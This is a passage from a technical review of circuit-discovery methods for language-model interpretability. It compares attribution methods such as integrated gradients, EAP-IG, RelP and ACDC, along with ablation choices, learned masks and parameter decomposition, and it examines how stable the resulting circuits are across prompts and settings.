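Edin and colleagues give an example with three tokens, whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1, so the gradient for each of the first two attention scores is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Ablating the first score moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Ablating both leaves only the third token, and the output falls to 0. They call this attention self-repair.

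Integrating over one attention score doesn't help. With enough steps, the integral equals the effect of changing that attention score alone, which is also zero. To put numbers on this, suppose that the first two tokens have attention scores of 10 and the third has 0, and that the baseline for the first two is −10:

| What moves | Change in output | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two attention scores | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
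| Both together | 0.9999 | 0.50 each |

When both attention scores move together, the path passes through a region where the third token competes with them for weight and the gradients are large. Even five steps are enough to attribute 0.47 to each score. But both scores move only if the counterfactual prompt changes both tokens. If it changes just one of two tokens that carry the same information, the attribution is again close to zero.

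To see whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues looked at heads in Llama-3.2 1B in which several tokens contributed substantially to the output. They compared the effect of ablating the two largest attention scores at once with the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. The joint effect was consistently larger, as expected if the tokens were redundant. They estimated the effects from the head's weights and gradients instead of rerunning the model, to exclude compensation by other components. The test therefore shows that redundancy is common within such heads, but not how much it distorts scores for the model as a whole.

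### Credit for contributing, or for being needed

Edin and colleagues argue that both attention scores deserve credit. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. The prisoner would have died even if one soldier had not fired, but both soldiers are responsible.

They don't extend this to components that start contributing only after another one has been removed. Even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he survived Sarajevo, we wouldn't list cancer as a cause of his death. By this rule, the name mover heads in the indirect-object circuit get credit even though ablating them lowers performance by only 5%, and the backup heads get none for what they do only after the name movers are ablated. A circuit chosen this way would do badly on circuit completeness,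 because the backup heads would keep the model working after the circuit was removed.

Integrated gradients can give a component a score that doesn't match the effect of removing it. Suppose the output is x + b, where b is a backup equal to 1 − x. On the real prompt, x is 1 and the backup is inactive. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output stays at 1, but integrated gradients gives x a score of +1 and b a score of −1.

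A score that matches the effect of removing a component is useful to researchers who plan to prune or edit a model, because they need to know what will happen without that component. If nothing will happen, zero is the right score. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that tests based on removal systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient, but accepts that components with a direct effect on the output may be all that matters for editing or pruning. This is a good argument for patching when the plan is to remove one component, but it doesn't justify removing two together just because each has a score of zero, and testing a circuit means removing thousands at once.

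Mueller also points out that when one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first doesn't always cause the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker survived because they ducked, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. A component can likewise affect a later component that matters for the answer without measurably affecting the answer itself. One feature in Pythia-70M helps continue numbered lists, and the published circuit for that behaviour showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller reran the method of Marks and colleagues with the feature's activation as the target and found a chain of earlier features, from detectors of single numbers to detectors of increasing sequences. The new circuit also included some irrelevant features that respond to citations in the particular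 texts used. A score can therefore accurately measure a component's effect on the final output and still be the wrong score for someone who wants to know how the model builds up its answer.

GIM's results don't settle what should get credit. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that its higher softmax temperature may help for reasons unrelated to redundancy. Their tests also remove more and more of the highest-scoring tokens, eventually including both members of a redundant pair, so they tend to favour a method that credits both.

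### Searching for the circuit directly

Some researchers avoid scoring components by gradients altogether. The best-known search method is ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works as follows:

1. Start with the full model and go through its components from the output back to the input.
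2. For each edge into the current component, replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the edge ablated permanently. Otherwise restore it.

ACDC tests each edge in a model that already lacks the edges it has removed. In an OR gate, it removes the first input it tests, because the other is still there, and must then keep the second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer whose two heads form an OR gate. ACDC kept one head, and a gradient-based scoring method kept neither.

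On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But its results depend on the threshold and sometimes on the order of the tests, and it tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. It is also slow. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACDC needs one forward pass per candidate edge. This is roughly a million passes in Llama 3.1 8B, where EAP-IG needs only a handful.

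### Choosing what to put in a component's place

Even if a score should match the effect of removing a component, researchers still have to choose what replaces the component's activations. Seth and colleagues note that switching between zeros, averages and activations from other prompts can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can damage a model's output. The replacement deletes the information the component carried about the prompt, which is the effect we want to measure. It may also "spoof" the later layers by giving them false information or a value they have never received. For example, suppose a component is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and the later layers output its square. The output is always 1, whatever the component's sign. Zero ablation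 and mean ablation both set the component to 0, which changes the output to 0 and makes the component look essential.

Optimal ablation replaces the component with whichever constant does the least harm on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between M(x, with the component set to a) and M(x)

Here M(x) is the model's normal output. In the example, a* is +1 or −1, and the measured importance is zero. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower loss than a*, because the average loss over randomly chosen values can't be lower than the loss for the best single value.

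Li and Janson tested this on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of that from zero ablation, 18% of that from using activations from other random prompts, and 33% of that from mean ablation. If they are right about spoofing, most of the apparent importance in earlier measurements came from the replacement value.

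One drawback of optimal ablation is that it requires gradient descent to find the constant for each component. The constant can also reproduce part of the component's effect. For example, if the correct answer to every prompt in the dataset were "are", a constant could promote "are". Optimal ablation also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, since replacing one input of an OR gate still has no effect.

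Li and Janson reject gradient methods, including conductance, as "inherently local". This criticism is fair for a single gradient but too strong for conductance, which adds up gradients over the whole path between two inputs.

### Learned masks

Like the gated version of integrated gradients, a learned mask puts gates on the components or edges, but it trains the gates to keep the output the same while as many as possible go to zero. Rounding the gates to 0 or 1 then gives a circuit. Unlike a score computed for one component at a time, a gate's value depends on which other components are removed.

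Training a mask takes longer, though. One such method, IBCircuit, trains for 1,000 epochs by default in the software that Seth and colleagues describe. Masks don't reliably recover redundant parts either. In the OR-gate test by Conmy and colleagues, a learned mask kept only one of the two heads, along with several unnecessary components.

A mask's starting values can affect which input it keeps. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, measuring effects in both directions reduced the average difference by about 90 edges for a learned mask, 22 for ACDC and 5 for edge attribution patching. Part of the variation between learned masks therefore seems to come from arbitrary choices between redundant edges.

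A more serious worry is that training a mask may find a circuit where none exists. Conmy and colleagues shuffled some of a small model's weights so that it could no longer repeat earlier sequences, then looked for a circuit that matched the original model's predictions. A learned mask still partly matched them, especially when the replacement values were zeros. Training had evidently produced useful behaviour by combining parts that weren't performing the task. ACDC was less prone to this.

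### From gradient scores to trained importance

In their work on parameter decomposition, one group of researchers moved from gradients to something like learned masks. Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights, instead of its activations, into components, and the model should need only a few of them on any given input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) presented the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It uses a gradient score to estimate how much each component matters for an input, then adds up the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the model's output. Errors in the scores do more harm here than in an ordinary circuit search, because the method then trains the wrong components.

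Braun and colleagues suspected that gradients were one reason the method was fragile, citing saturated softmaxes, and suggested using integrated gradients or learned masks instead. They had tried ablating the components one by one, mostly in a small hand-built network, and noticed little difference, but their doubt was about larger models.

The successor uses trained importance values. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) define a component as important for an input to the extent that one can't ablate it without changing the output. A small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component. Training then multiplies the component by a random mask

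m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn evenly from 0 to 1

A component with g = 1 always stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be kept, removed or partly removed. Training penalises changes in the output and also importance, through the sum of gᵖ over all components, with p > 0. Because the masks are random, a component only counts as unimportant if the output changes little under many combinations of partial removals.

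This still doesn't determine how to divide the credit in an OR gate. If x and y are both 1 and we multiply each by its mask, the output stays at 1 for every permitted mask as long as the two importances add up to at least 1. The split depends on the training setting p. If p is below 1, the solution with the lowest penalty gives one component an importance of 1 and the other 0. If p is above 1, it gives each ½.

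The new method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including some where the old one had failed, although the results for the multi-layer models varied with the random seed. This isn't clean evidence against gradient scores, because Bushnaq and colleagues also stopped fixing k in advance and changed the form of the components. They attribute one of the old method's mistakes to a badly chosen k.

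Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a language model with 67 million parameters. This version uses both random masks and masks chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. They criticise earlier work on learned masks for testing only the learned mask, because removing just some of the supposedly unimportant parts might change the output. For instance, if one part adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so the new method counts both as important.

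On average, the model needed 205 of about 10,000 active components at each token position. Keeping only the components with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The importance values also fail when the search for harmful masks runs long enough. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after a 20-step search and 40.2 after 320 steps, even though the masks affected only parts judged at least partly unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues want the values to be more robust than this, but not completely robust, because an attacker can exploit tiny effects that never matter in normal use.

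They still use gradient attributions to trace how the components influence one another, but acknowledge that these attributions underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax.

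## How stable the resulting circuits are

A researcher who repeats a circuit search with new prompts or another attribution method often gets a different circuit. Errors in the attribution scores are one reason. But a component's true effect also varies from prompt to prompt, the ablation and the rule for selecting edges affect the result, and the model may contain several circuits that are good enough. A better attribution method would reduce only the errors in the scores.

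### How score errors change a circuit

Suppose that the edge at rank r has a true score of 1/r and the circuit keeps the top 100 edges. A 10% error doesn't change which edge ranks first, because the first edge scores twice as high as the second. Further down, the scores are closer together. Raising the score of the edge at rank 110 by 10% gives 1.1/110 = 0.01, the same score as the edge at rank 100. In general, a 10% error moves an edge by about a tenth of its rank, which is one place at rank 10 and 100 places at rank 1,000. Errors of this size therefore barely move the strongest edges, but they can change which edges near the cut-off are included in the circuit.

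When the selected edges are turned into a connected graph, leaving out one important edge can remove many others, because an edge is useless if nothing reaches it. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, some of the subject–verb circuits ended up empty this way because one edge was scored too low.

Averaging over prompts reduces random error. If an edge's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of σ, its average over n prompts has a standard deviation of

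σ / √n

so 100 prompts reduce the random error by a factor of ten. An error that is the same on every prompt remains. If a saturated softmax makes the method score a head at 0.05 on every prompt when its true effect is 0.50, the average over a thousand prompts is still 0.05. The search will leave out this head every time, and the circuit will look perfectly stable.

Averaging can also hide real effects. An edge with an effect of +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. The same can happen within a single prompt if the method adds up a component's scores over token positions, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Averaging absolute values prevents this, but it also stops the noise from canceling. Normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of about 0.8σ, however many prompts one uses. The median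 can miss effects that occur on a minority of prompts. For example, it is zero for an edge that matters on a third of the prompts and does nothing on the rest.

### Exact effects vary too

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separated the variation in the true effects from the variation that attribution adds. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, they patched every edge of GPT-2 small on each prompt and compared the exact effects with EAP scores. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the size of the mean, was often close to 0.5 for the exact effects and above 1 for EAP.

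Even a perfect attribution method would therefore give scores that vary considerably between prompts. With 100 prompts, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 leaves a random error of 5% in the average, and a coefficient of 1 leaves 10%. EAP would need four times as many prompts to match the precision of exact patching, which is worthwhile given how many runs exact patching takes. But EAP's scores also tended to be smaller than the exact effects, and using more prompts won't correct a consistent underestimate.

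### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues then used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. They varied the prompts in three ways: they drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original (with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others left out), generated new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average overlap between two circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either).

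| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect objects, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect objects, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

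(The table leaves out GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. It had a perfect overlap, but its circuit seems to have consisted of a single edge.)

For two circuits of the same size with an overlap of J, the share of edges that differ is (1 − J)/(1 + J). An overlap of 0.39 means 44% of the edges change from one resample to the next, while an overlap of 0.88 means about 6% do.

Surprisingly, the bootstrap gives the least stable circuits. It is meant to imitate drawing new data, so the first two columns should be similar if the datasets are the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt than to sampling noise. A difference between the experiments seems a more likely explanation. On the indirect-object task in Llama, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but on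 only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to change the circuits' performance that much.

The same doubt applies to their conclusion that circuits are less stable in larger models. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small's circuits overlap far more than Llama's under bootstrap resampling, but with new datasets the overlaps are 0.88 for GPT-2 small and 0.86 for Llama.

Seth and colleagues found overlaps closer to the higher figures. They ran EAP-IG with three random seeds on six models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scoring whole heads and MLP blocks instead of edges. The overlap was between 0.80 and 0.92 on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was 0.83 and 0.80 respectively.

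### Settings, circuit size and adequacy

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and compared seven configurations of the settings. They measured each circuit's overlap with the most typical of the seven. They also list the circuits' sizes, so readers can calculate how many edges each pair shares.

For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the typical circuit had 20 edges. Using the median over prompts instead of the average, or average activations instead of corrupted ones, gave the same 20 edges. Changing the attribution method changed the circuit. EAP found 12 edges, nine of which were in the typical circuit, and EAP-IG-activations found five, of which only one was.

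In Llama Instruct on the greater-than task, the way of combining prompts mattered more. The typical circuit came from EAP-IG-inputs with average activations and had 28 edges. With corrupted activations, the method found 16 of those 28 edges and no others, so the overlap of 0.57 reflects only the difference in size. Also combining the prompts by the median gave a circuit of 10 edges, at most three of which were among the 16. This could be because some edges matter on only some of the prompts.

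The most extreme case is the indirect-object task in the ordinary Llama model. Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts gave a circuit of 448 edges, while EAP-IG-inputs gave a circuit of seven. Their overlap was only 0.016, even though the larger circuit contained all seven edges. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without the sizes of the circuits.

In Llama Instruct, five configurations gave indirect-object circuits of 3 to 12 edges. All five circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, and their KL divergences were the same to two digits. By the usual counting rule, this model has about 200,000 edges or more, so a dozen edges probably have almost no effect on the output. The circuits seem to be equally inadequate, so these results don't support the conclusion that the model has many adequate circuits and each method finds a different one.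 Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that instability doesn't prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

Seth and colleagues found a better candidate for a second adequate circuit in GPT-2 small, using contextual decomposition, a method that needs no gradients. The circuit scored 0.89 when they patched everything outside it and 1.00 when they set everything outside it to zero. Of its 15 highest-scoring components, 12 were MLP blocks and none was a head known to perform the indirect-object task, though the known heads may still have been in the circuit at lower ranks.

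The same tests show how much the choice of ablation matters. The EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP circuits all scored a perfect 1.00 with patching, but with zero ablation they scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22, respectively.

The choice of faithfulness target can also reverse which of two models appears to have the simpler circuit. Elimadi compared the smallest indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 models with ordinary and adversarial training, using the same attribution method throughout. At a target of 70%, the ordinary model needed 512 edges and the adversarially trained model needed 1,000. At 85% both needed 1,000, and at 95% the ordinary model needed 16,000 while the adversarially trained model needed 2,000.

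Some edges stay in the circuit under most changes of settings. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they found 330 circuits. Only 464 edges appeared in any circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30% of them, and seven appeared in more than 70%. Reporting how often each edge appears would be more informative than presenting a single circuit.

### Consistent methods that disagree

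*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds a separate circuit for every prompt, which reveals variation that averaging hides. The study covers five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it keeps the top 10% of components by EAP-IG or RelP. The task's circuit then consists of the components that appear for at least half of the prompts. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to this common set:

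| Median reuse | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Changing the method made much less difference than changing the size of the components. RelP's circuits of heads and blocks were somewhat less consistent, but its neuron circuits were only marginally more consistent.

High reuse doesn't necessarily indicate a well-defined mechanism. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, 26 of which are MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 23 components. In the two Gemma models, over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. If all 23 components were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 20 of them, whatever the prompts or the task. The study found that ablating another task's EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points, compared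 with 5.4 for RelP.

For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP, so these circuits were specific to their tasks despite their low reuse. The cut-off may explain part of the low reuse. The top 10% is 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, and most near the cut-off probably have tiny scores and are ranked almost arbitrarily. At the median rate of reuse, Llama-3.2-3B would still have a common core of roughly 900 to 1,800 neurons. Reuse remained low when the study kept only the top 1%, but even that is at least 2,300 neurons, over ten times as many as in the circuits that Arora and colleagues found sufficient for subject–verb agreement.

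More worryingly, the two methods' scores for heads and blocks on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The resulting task circuits had an overlap of 0.23, and the neuron circuits 0.16. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Random error can't easily explain the disagreement between RelP and EAP-IG, because each method selected much the same heads and blocks across a thousand prompts. Either at least one method has a bias that recurs from prompt to prompt, or the two measure different things. Besides using different backward rules, RelP took its gradient on the corrupted prompt alone, while EAP-IG averaged gradients at five points. The disagreement may be smaller at the very top of the ranking, since the two methods largely agreed on the top neurons in Pythia-1B.

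The choice of ablation method matters less here. Setting components to their average activations instead of zero produced accuracy losses that correlated at 0.97 with the original ones for heads and blocks. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

By one measure, EAP-IG's circuits of heads and MLP blocks were much better than RelP's. Ablating an EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, and the difference was 56% of the original accuracy. For RelP, it was 11%. But when a circuit contains most of the MLP blocks, too few remain for a random set to match its composition, so part of EAP-IG's advantage may come from a poorly matched control.

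### Finding circuits without counterfactual prompts

The circuit also varies with the choice of counterfactual prompt. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts to GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the embeddings, the circuit changed with the amount of noise. The components that respond to a small change may really differ from those that respond to a large one, so this variation isn't necessarily an error. But it means a circuit describes the model's response to a particular change.

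*Beyond Patching* tries to avoid the problem by using paraphrases in place of counterfactual prompts. Its method, spectral circuit analysis, assumes that gradients for different wordings of the same prompt share the directions that matter for the task and differ only in noise. It works as follows:

1. Take 100 prompts for a task and write five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases.
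2. For the attention heads of each layer, and separately for its MLP matrices, use singular value decomposition to find the main directions that the 100 gradients have in common.
3. Measure each head's or matrix's share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights. Multiply this by how closely the gradients in its group agree across the 100 prompts.

The product is the importance score. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a head supports the right answer or works against it. The method still needs a wrong answer, because the loss compares the right answer with an alternative.

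Each method ranked the attention heads on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. More and more of the top-ranked heads were then replaced with their corrupted values to measure how quickly the model lost the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, the new method did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on nine tasks and somewhat worse on three. In Pythia-160M, it did about as well on six. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its top ten heads all belonged to the known circuit of 26 heads, as did EAP-IG's. Over the full ranking, its average precision was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP family, mainly because it gave too low a rank to heads that detect repeated tokens.

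Using more paraphrases didn't improve average precision, which was 0.68 with two per prompt, 0.66 with five and 0.65 with fifteen. If differences in wording were the main source of error, averaging over more paraphrases should have improved the ranking. The remaining error is more likely a bias towards some kinds of heads.

The paper presents the method as a way to find consistent circuits, but it doesn't measure whether two sets of paraphrases give more similar circuits with this method than with EAP-IG. Its results therefore show comparable performance without counterfactual prompts, but they don't show greater stability. EAP-IG and RelP can both improve faithfulness, but no study here establishes that either makes circuits more stable when the prompts change.

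### Checks for a claim about a circuit

Five checks would catch most of these failures:

1. **Conservation error.** Compare the sum of the scores with the change in output, using the embeddings' scores for EAP-IG. In Makino and colleagues' tests, some sums were still far off after 1,000 steps. With a zero baseline, RelP's scores add up by design, so for RelP this check can reveal a coding mistake but not a bad score.
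2. **Several step counts.** Find the circuit with 5, 10 and 20 steps, for example, and compare the selected components as well as the scores. Two steps were too few for Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit. Méloux and colleagues didn't vary the number of steps, so sampling error may account for some of the instability they found.
3. **Resampling.** Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. For circuits of equal size, this allows about 11% of the edges to change. The standard is too strict for a circuit of seven edges, where replacing a single edge lowers the overlap to 0.75. It helps to report the circuits' sizes and how often each component appears, and to repeat the search with paraphrases and another reasonable counterfactual.
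4. **A second method.** Resampling can't detect a bias that affects every prompt. EAP-IG and RelP both gave consistent circuits of heads and blocks, yet these had an overlap of only 0.23. Components that both methods select are safer to interpret, though two gradient methods can still share a blind spot. The comparison should use the same prompts, ablation and number of components.
5. **Direct patching.** Patch the selected components one at a time on new prompts, and then ablate them together. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged, even though its neurons had high scores on at least half of the prompts. Patching a few hundred components takes little computation compared with patching the whole model. It can't find components that the scores missed, so one should also patch random groups of those left out,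 as Kramár and colleagues did.
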